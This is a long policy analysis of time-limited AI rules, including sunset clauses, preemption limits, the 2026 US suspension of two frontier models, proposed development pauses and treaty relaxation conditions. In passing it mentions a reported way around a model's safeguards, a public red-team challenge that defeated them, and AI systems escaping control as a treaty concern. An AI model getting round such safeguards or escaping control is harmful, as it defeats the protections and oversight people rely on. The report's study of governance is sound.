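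Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it replaced the law, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, so the original duties never applied to anyone. The replacement may be better, but nobody can judge the original law by its results.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Despite the title, the text has no end date or scheduled review and does not mention what would replace the measures. They cannot harden in the strict sense of outlasting an intended end, because none was set. The word "interim" is a weaker basis for expecting a temporary arrangement than the Palestinians had in Article III(4) of Oslo II, which set a five-year limit.

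### A three-year limit on overriding the states

In the United States, the argument is over a time limit on *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In May 2025, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, after an attempt to shorten it to five years failed.

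If each year is again valued at 90 percent of the one before, Gersen's arithmetic puts an objecting state's loss from three years of preemption at 27 percent of its loss from permanent preemption. The figure rises to 85 percent if the state sees an 80 percent chance that Congress will then make the preemption permanent. The research tax credit is not an encouraging precedent for such a state.

The default would at least favour the states, whose power to regulate would return if Congress did nothing for three years. Developers would have to campaign for an extension or for permanent federal rules. That gives the industry a reason to want a national law, which it would lack under permanent preemption. The sunset could also weaken the case for preemption, because developers want one predictable set of rules and a state could spend the three years writing a law to take effect the day after. No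 sunset can undo the reliance that builds up in the meantime. Three years covers several generations of AI models, so a state that regained its powers would be regulating products and companies that had developed without its rules, and the companies could have come to rely on the absence of a law just as they can on a licence.

Gaikwad and colleagues observe that Congress has not preempted state AI laws, so none of this has been tested. The proposals they reviewed focus on development and leave states free to decide how their own agencies buy AI. A state could keep writing rules for the systems it uses, even if Congress preempted its laws on developers.

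### How rare real expiry dates are

Two surveys suggest that sunset clauses are unusual in digital law. Schrepel examined eight EU digital acts adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms and the Data Act. He scored them on fourteen features that might help a law adapt. Review clauses are common and typically set a review every three to five years, and about three quarters of the acts require officials to collect some data on their effects. But six of the eight soften their review clauses with phrases such as "where appropriate", and in all eight only the Commission can start a revision.

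The study's fourteen features do not include expiry, so it does not strictly count sunset clauses. It does show that legislators chose reviews instead. None of the eight acts ends on a set date, and all stay in force if a review is missed or empty.

For *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws, policies and proposals on online misinformation from 1995 to 2025, of which 282 are in force. Sunset clauses and compulsory legislative reviews are uncommon among them, except in Covid-19 emergency measures. Many of those emergency measures had fixed end dates, and they make up a substantial part of the 34 measures that were repealed, withdrawn or struck down by courts.

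The Covid-19 exception may not carry over to AI rules. An emergency has a visible end, so a rule that expires with it may need no careful judgement about whether it worked. AI rules have no such natural end point. The survey also leaves out states and provinces, so it would not include a law like California's, and misinformation is only one part of AI policy. Even so, both surveys suggest that legislators who regulate digital technology usually write permanent rules and promise to review them.

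### Six dates and what became of them

The scanning regulation and the four face recognition measures have reached seven end dates between them. The table sorts six of these and leaves out Italy's second date, at the end of 2025, because this report lacks reliable evidence about what followed.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reviewed, then renewed | EU scanning in 2024, on weak evidence; New York's school ban on face recognition, made permanent |
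| Reviewed, then ended | New York's ban on other biometric tools in schools, which passed to districts |
| Hardening | Italy's suspension in 2023; Amazon's pause in 2021 |
| Unreviewed lapse | California's body camera ban in 2023; EU scanning in April 2026, through deadlock |

New York appears twice because its one date led to two decisions. Several other placements are debatable. Legislators extended the scanning exemption in 2024 after a review that left its main question unanswered, and a stricter reader would call that hardening. By 2026 they had debated the exemption at length, so "unreviewed" means only that they reached no joint decision. Amazon may have examined its pause carefully in private. Moving one date to another row changes each row's share by about seventeen percentage points, so it is better not to quote percentages.

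The sample is small and uneven. Two of the six dates come from one regulation. Four of the five measures concern face recognition, which many people already distrusted when the bans began, and only the scanning exemption grants a permission. The sample leaves out government orders and company limits on particular AI models, which are newer still. Like the well-known peace agreements, these cases were not randomly selected.

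New York's measure nonetheless deserves extra weight among the six cases. It was the only one that made the end of a restriction depend on a finished study, and the only one in which the study plainly shaped what happened next. The scanning exemption was also reviewed, but its end date did not depend on the reviews.

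## Temporary limits on frontier models, imposed and proposed

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of the world's most capable AI models. Unlike New York's school ban, the restriction required no study and had no set end date. It lasted less than three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block risky requests). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

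Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

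The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. But reporters saw copies, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two legal grounds. One is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The other is a section of the 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department impose "interim controls" on emerging technologies.

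The U.S. Code sets no limit on how long interim controls can last. The department must report to Congress at least every 180 days on its actions under that section, but a missed report does not end a control. Unlike earlier export control statutes, the 2018 law has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Like China's Interim Measures, the restriction had no intended end date.

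Anthropic complied but objected. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the method narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said such letters need no formal approval from other departments.

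On 18 June four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction, when it would decide and who would make the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A well-drafted temporary restriction specifies all three from the day it takes effect.

On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day.

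### What ended the suspension

The restriction had no sunset clause, so Lutnick had to decide to end it. His public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a letter in which he also listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Officials appear to have reviewed the restriction before ending it, but outsiders cannot judge the review because the government published no criteria.

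Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. How much this mattered is unclear. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in the report. If so, the classifier removed little extra danger, and the commitments probably did more to persuade the government. But if the government was right about the danger, the classifier may have been decisive.

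Both sides had reasons to settle quickly. Anthropic had lost its best products weeks after filing confidentially to go public. The government had deprived American organisations and allied countries of a tool for cyber defence. The order was aimed at foreigners but also hurt American users, because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. In Fearon's bargaining model, a standoff ends sooner when it badly hurts both sides. Under Oslo II, delay hurt mostly the Palestinians. A small developer whose model no government agency wanted might have waited much longer under the same letter.

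The arrangement that replaced the suspension has no published end date either. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power to help. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The government can therefore back these open-ended commitments with the threat of another open-ended restriction. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's preferred process.

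### OpenAI's delay and the executive order

OpenAI accepted a similar limit without being ordered to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government, and held back the public release at the government's request. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability "in the coming weeks". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had released the model publicly by 9 July.

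*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how authorities and companies halt AI systems, traces the government's influence over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI could have refused the request, but the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier gave it good reason to comply. OpenAI's estimate of "weeks" was a loose target, and the company met it.

Neither limit rested on the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section that created the framework explicitly did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

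Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that has given the government its 30 days needs no further permission under the order to release its model, even if the testers have not finished. Officials who wanted more time would have to persuade the developer or use another legal power, as with Anthropic.

### Forty instruments and no full rule for restarting

A dedicated AI law might not have specified when Anthropic could restart either. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including technical standards, company policies, and laws from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to build in a way of stopping it. None fully sets out when operation may resume.

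Even the binding rules specify little about what happens after a stop. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it "to a halt in a safe state", but does not define a safe state. One of Korea's laws lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Vietnam's AI law goes a little further by letting the authorities require a reassessment of the system, as well as its suspension, after a serious incident.

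The most specific restart rule in the study comes from a California bill that did not pass. If a user of a companion chatbot showed a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the company would have had to stop the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do. OpenAI's safety policy also has a restart condition. If a model reaches the highest risk level, the company promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards to match. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest.

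Like New York's school ban, each of these rules depends on a condition, but a narrow one. A moderator can review one conversation in minutes, and a company can check its own security controls. It is much harder to write a condition for restarting a general-purpose model that officials have judged dangerous.

Readers should not treat seven in forty as a rate, because Perez counted voluntary company policies alongside statutes and counted thirteen state laws on companion chatbots separately. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and some of those may have fuller rules for reinstating a permit. Still, the lack of a complete restart rule in any of these varied documents is striking, because anyone who drafts a power to stop a system can expect its operator to ask when it may start again.

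### A short pause, then a long moratorium

An international halt would raise the same question for every advanced model at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how one might work. Barnett and Scher, of the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI development on its present course is likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They want governments to build the legal and technical means for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development before one is needed.

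Apart from any emergency response, the halt would have two main stages, a short-term pause lasting months to years and then a moratorium lasting years, decades or even centuries. The pause is necessary because the institutions and monitoring a moratorium needs will not be ready immediately. The United States might pause alone and use the time to negotiate with others if it had a large enough lead, but China would have to pause too if that lead were small.

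Governments could lift the halt once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI development would not cause catastrophe. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that researchers lack even a theoretical plan for reaching that point, and they do not specify who would decide when it had come.

Barnett and Scher's proposal for a pause followed by a moratorium repeats much of Oslo II's structure. The parties would accept a limited arrangement first, build institutions while it lasted, and settle the hardest terms later. Barnett and Scher write that the question of what to do during the moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future". They do not say what would happen by default if the pause ended before the moratorium was ready.

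Barnett and Scher recognise that the interim period could make the next stage harder. Chips and technical knowledge might spread during the pause, or the public might turn against a moratorium. Settlement growth had a similar effect under Oslo II. They therefore ask which decisions governments must make before the pause begins. Their agenda is a list of about 400 research questions, so it can reasonably leave that question open, but a treaty that did so would have the same defect as Oslo II.

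The comparison with Oslo is weaker in several respects, including verification. Israelis and Palestinians could see new settlements and military raids, and argued mainly about whether the agreement allowed them. A breach of an AI pause might stay hidden, because the same chips can run both dangerous and harmless work. Governments can find large collections of advanced chips, which few companies make, but Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

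Oslo II also had only two parties, while a lasting moratorium would have to cover every country able to build dangerous systems, so more countries could hold out for better terms or leave. However, the United States and China might each be able to resume development if the other did, as the superpowers could under the SALT freeze. That would give each of them a stronger position than the Palestinians had.

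AI also changes much faster than the West Bank did under Oslo II. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. A two-year pause would last more than three times that long, so American developers could lose their lead if they paused alone.

Barnett and Scher worry far more that a moratorium will lapse early than that it will become permanent. People who expect large benefits from AI, or who distrust whoever controls the computing power, see permanence as the greater danger. Barnett and Scher take the concern about control seriously, rating the risk of harmful lock-in under their preferred plan as medium and asking how governments could control computing centrally without becoming authoritarian.

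### How a treaty limiting AI might end

Finke's paper focuses on how such an agreement should end. It assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. Other countries might stay outside the treaty, with some ability to build advanced AI but less than the parties have. The parties would end the treaty gradually by raising the cap, and Finke calls anything that lets them raise it a "relaxation condition".

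Finke looked for precedents in nine agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before then. Several had fixed terms, which Koremenos found to be common in treaties generally. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that the two governments extended by five years. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out, and the treaty has now expired. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

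Finke then judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* means the condition reflects whether the risk has fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell when it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* means members keep a plausible way out, and *precedent* means similar conditions have worked before. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

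| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
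| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they illustrate the main difficulty. A date is easy to verify, but reaching it does not show that AI has become safer. Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the best measure of safety, but a test of it can mislead. Finke describes an exercise in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none defeated them on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated the safeguards on all ten within five days.

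The other conditions are open to manipulation. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an AI incident. If the treaty could end only after particular countries had joined a global project, any one of them could keep the limits in force by not joining.

Finke's recommendation combines three of the options. The agreement would end after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape control. The members would have to agree on the conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

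### Whether Finke's plan postpones the hardest question

Finke postpones specifying the conditions, so the table cannot rate their accuracy. Accuracy is the criterion Finke values most, so the recommendation leaves the most important part of the design for negotiators to settle within five years.

There are good reasons to wait before setting the terms for lifting the limits. Finke expects that experts surveyed today would give many contradictory answers about when AI development is safe, and that their views will converge as the risks become clearer. Waiting would also show how the limits affect safety research. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before accepting firm limits. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. But the Vienna Convention did not restrict emissions, so countries that wanted restrictions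 had to keep negotiating. Finke's treaty would impose the limits first and leave the terms for lifting them until later, which is closer to Oslo II.

Finke's default is clearer than Oslo II's. The wording implies that the treaty ends after five years if its members agree on nothing, so they would have less room to argue about whether it still bound them. However, that default favours whichever member most wants to resume development. That member can reject every proposed condition and wait, as the X-ray developer does when it expects an extension. Barnett and Scher think the necessary safety research could take decades. If they are right, the members will probably reach year five with the research unfinished, and a two-year extension will not give them enough time to complete it.

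The need for agreement adds to the problem. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 parties. If each had a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept is

$$0.95^{33} \approx 0.18$$

With two parties it would be about 90 percent. Real governments influence each other, so the true figure could be much higher. Finke also suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members might be enough, although countries outside the group would then have less reason to join.

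A fixed cap would also weaken while the members negotiated. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years developers could stay under the cap and train a system that would have needed 32 times the permitted amount at the start. This rate is hypothetical, but Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a cap. If the new organisation took too long, the treaty might still be in force without preventing the systems it was meant to stop.

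The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to train a system at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built such a data centre so far is about four months, so members with a longer notice period might be unable to respond in time. Four months is short for a treaty. About 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

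The clause also makes the five-year commitment less firm. A member could leave four months after declaring that extraordinary events had occurred, and the other members might dispute whether they had. Many countries still do not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke would drop the clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

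### Pacing and blocking proposals in the United States

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific proposal that included evaluators working inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints based on what models can do. Politicians were also working on ways to stop a system already in use or block a new one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

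| Proposal | Main measure | Reported time limit | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a system after a defined incident | None | Introduced 23 July and sent to a House subcommittee; not law by early October |
| Amodei's pacing proposal | Evaluators inside companies and capability checkpoints | None | The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it on 12 September |
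| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Company controls and outside audits | None | The president and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September |
| Senate draft | The government could block the release of certain unsafe models | None | No published text by 14 September |

A capability checkpoint has an advantage over a date because it applies whether AI advances faster or slower than expected. But companies that reach one need to know what result would let them continue and how long they might have to wait for it. They could also abandon a voluntary arrangement when a competitor pulled ahead. The White House accord leaves them free to do the same, because it is voluntary and has no provision for halting a system, according to Perez. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the accord itself says it may make sense to turn its controls into law over time.

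The Senate draft would let a company challenge a blocking decision in federal court, where a judge could examine whether the government had good reasons for it. The effect of a missed deadline would depend on how the senators write the power. If the government had to object within a set period, the company could release the model once that period passed without an objection, but if the company needed approval, the model would stay off the market while the government said nothing, as happened under the June letter.

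In mid-September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act would limit its override to three years, but Stan mentions no such limit in the Senate draft.

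## Design features that change the outcome

Many design features can make a time limit more likely to end in a considered decision. The evidence for them falls into three grades. A feature is *tested* if someone changed it, or something close to it, and compared the results. It is *observed* if it appears in real cases whose outcomes may have other causes, and *argued* if only reasoning supports it. None of the tests involved an AI rule.

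### Stating exactly what expires

The dispute over 4 May 1999 arose because Oslo II did not specify everything that ended that day. The SALT freeze, which had an end date for the whole agreement, caused no such dispute. A drafter can avoid this problem by listing every permission, duty and power in a rule and stating what applies to each from the day after the end date. In the X-ray licence, the developer's permission to sign up hospitals might end on 1 March 2029 while its duty to report missed tumours continues for another year, because some misses are discovered only when a patient falls ill.

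The list should include transition clauses like the one that kept Section 702 surveillance going. It should also identify the AI system by version. Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that since 8 October 2026 Google has redirected requests for its model gemini-3.7-flash to a successor. A licence that named only the older model might now cover one that nobody has reviewed.

Precision has few drawbacks when a regulator sets the terms, but it has more in a negotiation, where vagueness may be what persuades both sides to sign, as in Bougainville. The evidence on precision is only observational, and the agreements it comes from also differed in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of precision.

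### Setting the default against whoever gains from delay

A developer that keeps its licence while talks continue has little reason to finish them. The best evidence that a different default changes behaviour comes from Oregon's school budget votes and the laboratory games with deadlines. Changing the default has therefore been tested, but not in a setting similar to licensing.

A regulator can cause delay too. If every unfinished review ends a licence, an understaffed or hostile agency can remove a good product by doing nothing. EU pesticide law partly addresses this. The first approval of a pesticide's active substance lasts up to ten years. The European Commission can extend an approval that is about to expire before officials have decided on renewal, but only if the delay is beyond the applicant's control.

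The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025) summarises three judgments on this rule. The EU's General Court held that the Commission must examine in each case whether the applicant contributed to the delay. An applicant may have done so by sending inadequate data, even when officials are partly to blame. An AI licence could use the same test and deny an extension to a developer that submitted its data late. The two sides could then also argue over who caused a delay, so the licence should set a deadline for each set of data.

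### Capping reliance

A limit on users or uses is meant to keep the threat of ending a licence believable, as it did in the bargaining example. The nearest real evidence concerns TikTok. In 2024 Congress ordered the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of it or lose access to American app stores. President Trump repeatedly put off enforcement. Explaining the third delay in June 2025, his press secretary called the app "wildly popular" (Fortune, 2025). By January 2026 more than 200 million Americans were using it (Huamani, 2026).

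TikTok's popularity was only one reason for the delays, and Trump was also trying to arrange a sale. Nobody had capped TikTok's users, so the example shows the problem but doesn't test whether a cap would fix it.

A cap reduces the evidence a regulator can collect, but perhaps not by much. Suppose each hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, one in 200 shows a tumour, and the smallest group of patients that the regulator wants to study makes up 5 percent of the total. Each hospital then sees ten tumours a year in that group. If the system misses 10 percent of them, a one-year study of $h$ hospitals measures the miss rate with a margin of error, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, of

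$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10h}}$$

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 4 hospitals, 3 with 40 and 1 with 400. Going from 40 hospitals to 400 would multiply reliance by ten and narrow the margin by two percentage points. These numbers are invented. A regulator would need more hospitals if the hospitals differed widely.

The main drawback is that patients at the forty-first hospital go without a useful system. Counting users can also miss how much they depend on it. Section 702 has few users, but they include the officials who brief the president. Limiting how much a system is used may work better in such cases. For example, the licence could require radiologists to read a fifth of all scans without the system, so that they keep the skill.

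### Starting the evidence before the permission

Congress took this approach in its 2022 drug reform, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. This counts as an observed feature, but the reform is too recent to show whether it speeds up decisions.

Regulators need to be ready as well. Frazier recommends *sunrise clauses*, under which a law takes effect only after the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. His example is California's privacy agency, which missed its legal deadlines for writing rules, so a court delayed the rules. A sunrise clause in the X-ray licence might require the regulator to hire evaluators before any hospital switches the system on.

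This feature is safer for a licence than for a restriction. Opponents of a restriction could prevent it from starting by denying the regulator money for staff. Early studies also favour large developers, which can pay for them before they have any sales. Some evidence, such as how doctors behave once they rely on a system, exists only after launch, so a licence can require the developer to have started a study but not to have finished it.

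### An independent review that leaves time to act

New York's ban on face recognition in schools is the clearest example of a successful review among the AI cases, but it is only one case. Legislators can run into trouble when they start too close to the deadline, as they did with the EU's message-scanning rules. A review should leave enough time for a decision and an appeal.

Who can start a review also matters. In an opinion published by the Council of the EU, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, argues that the European Food Safety Authority should be able to call for a new assessment of pesticides with unlimited approval. The choice would then not rest with the Commission and national governments alone. For AI laws, Frazier suggests that university law centres could carry out independent evaluations, using criteria that legislators set in advance.

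Independent reviews cost money, as the US states with sunset laws found. Evaluators who report nine months before a licence expires also cannot cover those last nine months, so they would need to add a short update near the end. The evidence for this feature comes from observation.

### Limiting extensions

The TikTok law strictly limited extensions. The ban was to start 270 days after enactment, and the president could extend that period once, by up to 90 days (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Under the U.S. Code, he first had to certify to Congress that a path to a sale existed, that the parties had made significant progress and that binding legal agreements were in place.

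Trump instead ordered officials not to enforce the law for 75 days. A Brookings analysis described this as a way to avoid signing a false certification. He postponed the deadline five times in all, according to The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version*. Investors completed a deal for the American business in January 2026, a year after the original deadline. By April 2025 his executive orders had drawn more than 130 lawsuits, but Fortune (2025) reported that none challenged the TikTok delay. A limit on extensions has little force unless someone is able and willing to go to court over it.

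In the pesticide cases, environmental groups went to court to challenge the fourth extension for glyphosate, the fifth for boscalid and the sixth for dimoxystrobin. The General Court ruled that extensions are exceptional and may not be automatic, and that each must last as long as the remaining work needs, "neither more nor less". It also objected to the Commission's habit of repeatedly granting short extensions. But the judgments came three to four years after the extensions.

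The Commission has since proposed ending routine re-approval for most of these substances, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*. PAN Europe, one of the groups that won in court, says the Commission justifies this by pointing to delays in renewals. It also cites an estimate that 49 substances would automatically gain unlimited approval. Foodwatch, another campaign group, says a draft in the European Parliament would also include about 200 substances awaiting reassessment. Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) reports that Parliament will not vote until 2027.

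The most serious objection to strict limits is that a government may abolish the deadlines if reviewers don't have the staff to meet them. A limit on extensions therefore needs a realistic budget for reviews. The effect of such limits has been observed in New Caledonia, which finally held its elections after a court ruled out further delay. The case for requiring a recorded vote on each extension rests only on argument. A recorded vote would show who was responsible, but Congress voted repeatedly to extend the research tax credit without much sign of closer scrutiny.

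### A body that can decide disputes

Under Oslo II, either side could block arbitration by withholding consent. Two months after it was signed, negotiators at Dayton, Ohio, settled the war in Bosnia but could not agree which of the country's two parts, the Federation or Republika Srpska, should control the town of Brčko. Republika Srpska kept temporary control, but unlike under Oslo II, both sides agreed in advance to accept the presiding arbitrator's decision as final.

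Republika Srpska held the town, so it stood to gain from delay. It sent nobody to the first procedural meeting, in August 1996, and at first submitted no written statement, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *International Arbitration*. The case went ahead anyway, and in 1998 the arbitrators told Republika Srpska that it would have to prove it was complying with the peace agreement. It failed, and the Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Final Award* (1999) placed the area under a new district government independent of both sides. The arbitrators kept the power to give the whole district to one side if the other seriously obstructed the plan.

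The temporary arrangement still became entrenched while the case was pending. The Office of the High Representative, which oversees the Bosnian peace agreement, acknowledged that the decision was due within a year, but it came more than two years late. *The Brčko Final Award of 5 March 1999* (2004) recounts that the tribunal first set up its own interim regime and then extended it. By 1999 about 26,000 displaced Serbs were living in Brčko, mostly in homes that belonged to Bosniaks and Croats. Only 142 of the Serb families had applied to return to the Federation.

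A body that decides disputes therefore needs its own deadline, as well as someone to carry out its decisions. Brčko had an international supervisor who could issue orders, and a panel for AI licences could rely on national courts, but a treaty between the United States and China would have nothing as strong. The evidence for this feature is observed.

### Triggers tied to the model as well as the calendar

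An AI system can change long before its licence expires. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first tests, in September 2025, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name but showed a different pattern of bias. New York City, however, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

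Providers give between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. In both cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the actual notice was shorter. Every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities, though by different amounts. A reviewer might therefore be able to keep a finding that holds across many models and remeasure only its size. Facchini repeated each test only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The study recommends a new audit whenever a model changes, and a record of which version produced each response.

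Aviation already uses a version of this rule. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes DO-330, a standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft systems. If neither the tool nor its setting has changed, the tool's approval carries over. If only the setting has changed, the applicant must show that the new setting is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant needs a new approval for whatever the change affects. An applicant who shows nothing loses the approval, which reverses the usual default for AI. The closest match in AI regulation is an FDA arrangement in which a developer defines in advance how it may change a medical algorithm and what performance would require a new submission.

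The paper proposes similar validity conditions for AI governance documents, such as the written instructions that tell an AI agent what it may do. Besides events and a maximum interval, each document should list the assumptions behind it, because an assumption can fail without any visible event. For instance, a proof that a drone's collision-avoidance software works may hold only if the sensors are perfect. None of the 34 documents in the paper's sample had a trigger of any kind. The paper's author also designed the scoring method, and AI models did the rating, but judging whether a document contains any trigger leaves little room for bias.

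*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that regulators could suspend or revoke after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope or a new official threshold. A public log would show each revocation, so insurers and operators would know a system's current status.

A trigger based on a model's capability is harder to write than one based on a change of version. Finke points out that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate manipulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that a US licensing agency would have to support its criteria with evidence, and that AI will plausibly advance faster than the agency can write rules. Frequent triggers could also keep a product under permanent review, since OpenAI alone changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can alter a model's output. Rules still need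 a calendar date to cover changes that nobody notices.

| Feature | Grade | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact list of what expires | Observed | Cases that differ only in wording |
| Default against the party that gains from delay | Tested | A test on licences |
| Cap on users or uses | Argued | Outcomes of capped licences |
| Evidence begun before permission | Observed | Results of the 2022 drug reform |
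| Independent review well before expiry | Observed | More than one clear success |
| Limit on extensions | Observed | A success without a court behind it |
| Recorded vote on extensions | Argued | A comparison with unrecorded decisions |
| Body able to decide disputes | Observed | Cases about AI licences |
| Triggers for changes to the product | Observed | Results for AI systems |
| Triggers for capability | Argued | A measure that is hard to manipulate |

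### When the default itself does harm

Hospitals can lose a working AI system if its temporary approval expires by default, and a temporary restriction that continues by default can keep a harmless model off the market for years. Drafters can reduce both risks, but each remedy has a weakness.

For a licence, the usual remedy is a *wind-down period*, in which the developer can take no new customers and existing ones have a fixed time to switch. The Brčko arbitrators took a similar approach, keeping existing laws in force while the supervisor introduced the new government over several months, because they feared that abrupt change would make matters worse. But a generous wind-down can turn into another extension, as the Section 702 transition clause nearly did. It should therefore have its own end date, and the developer should earn nothing from it. It should not apply if the regulator ends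 a licence because the product is dangerous.

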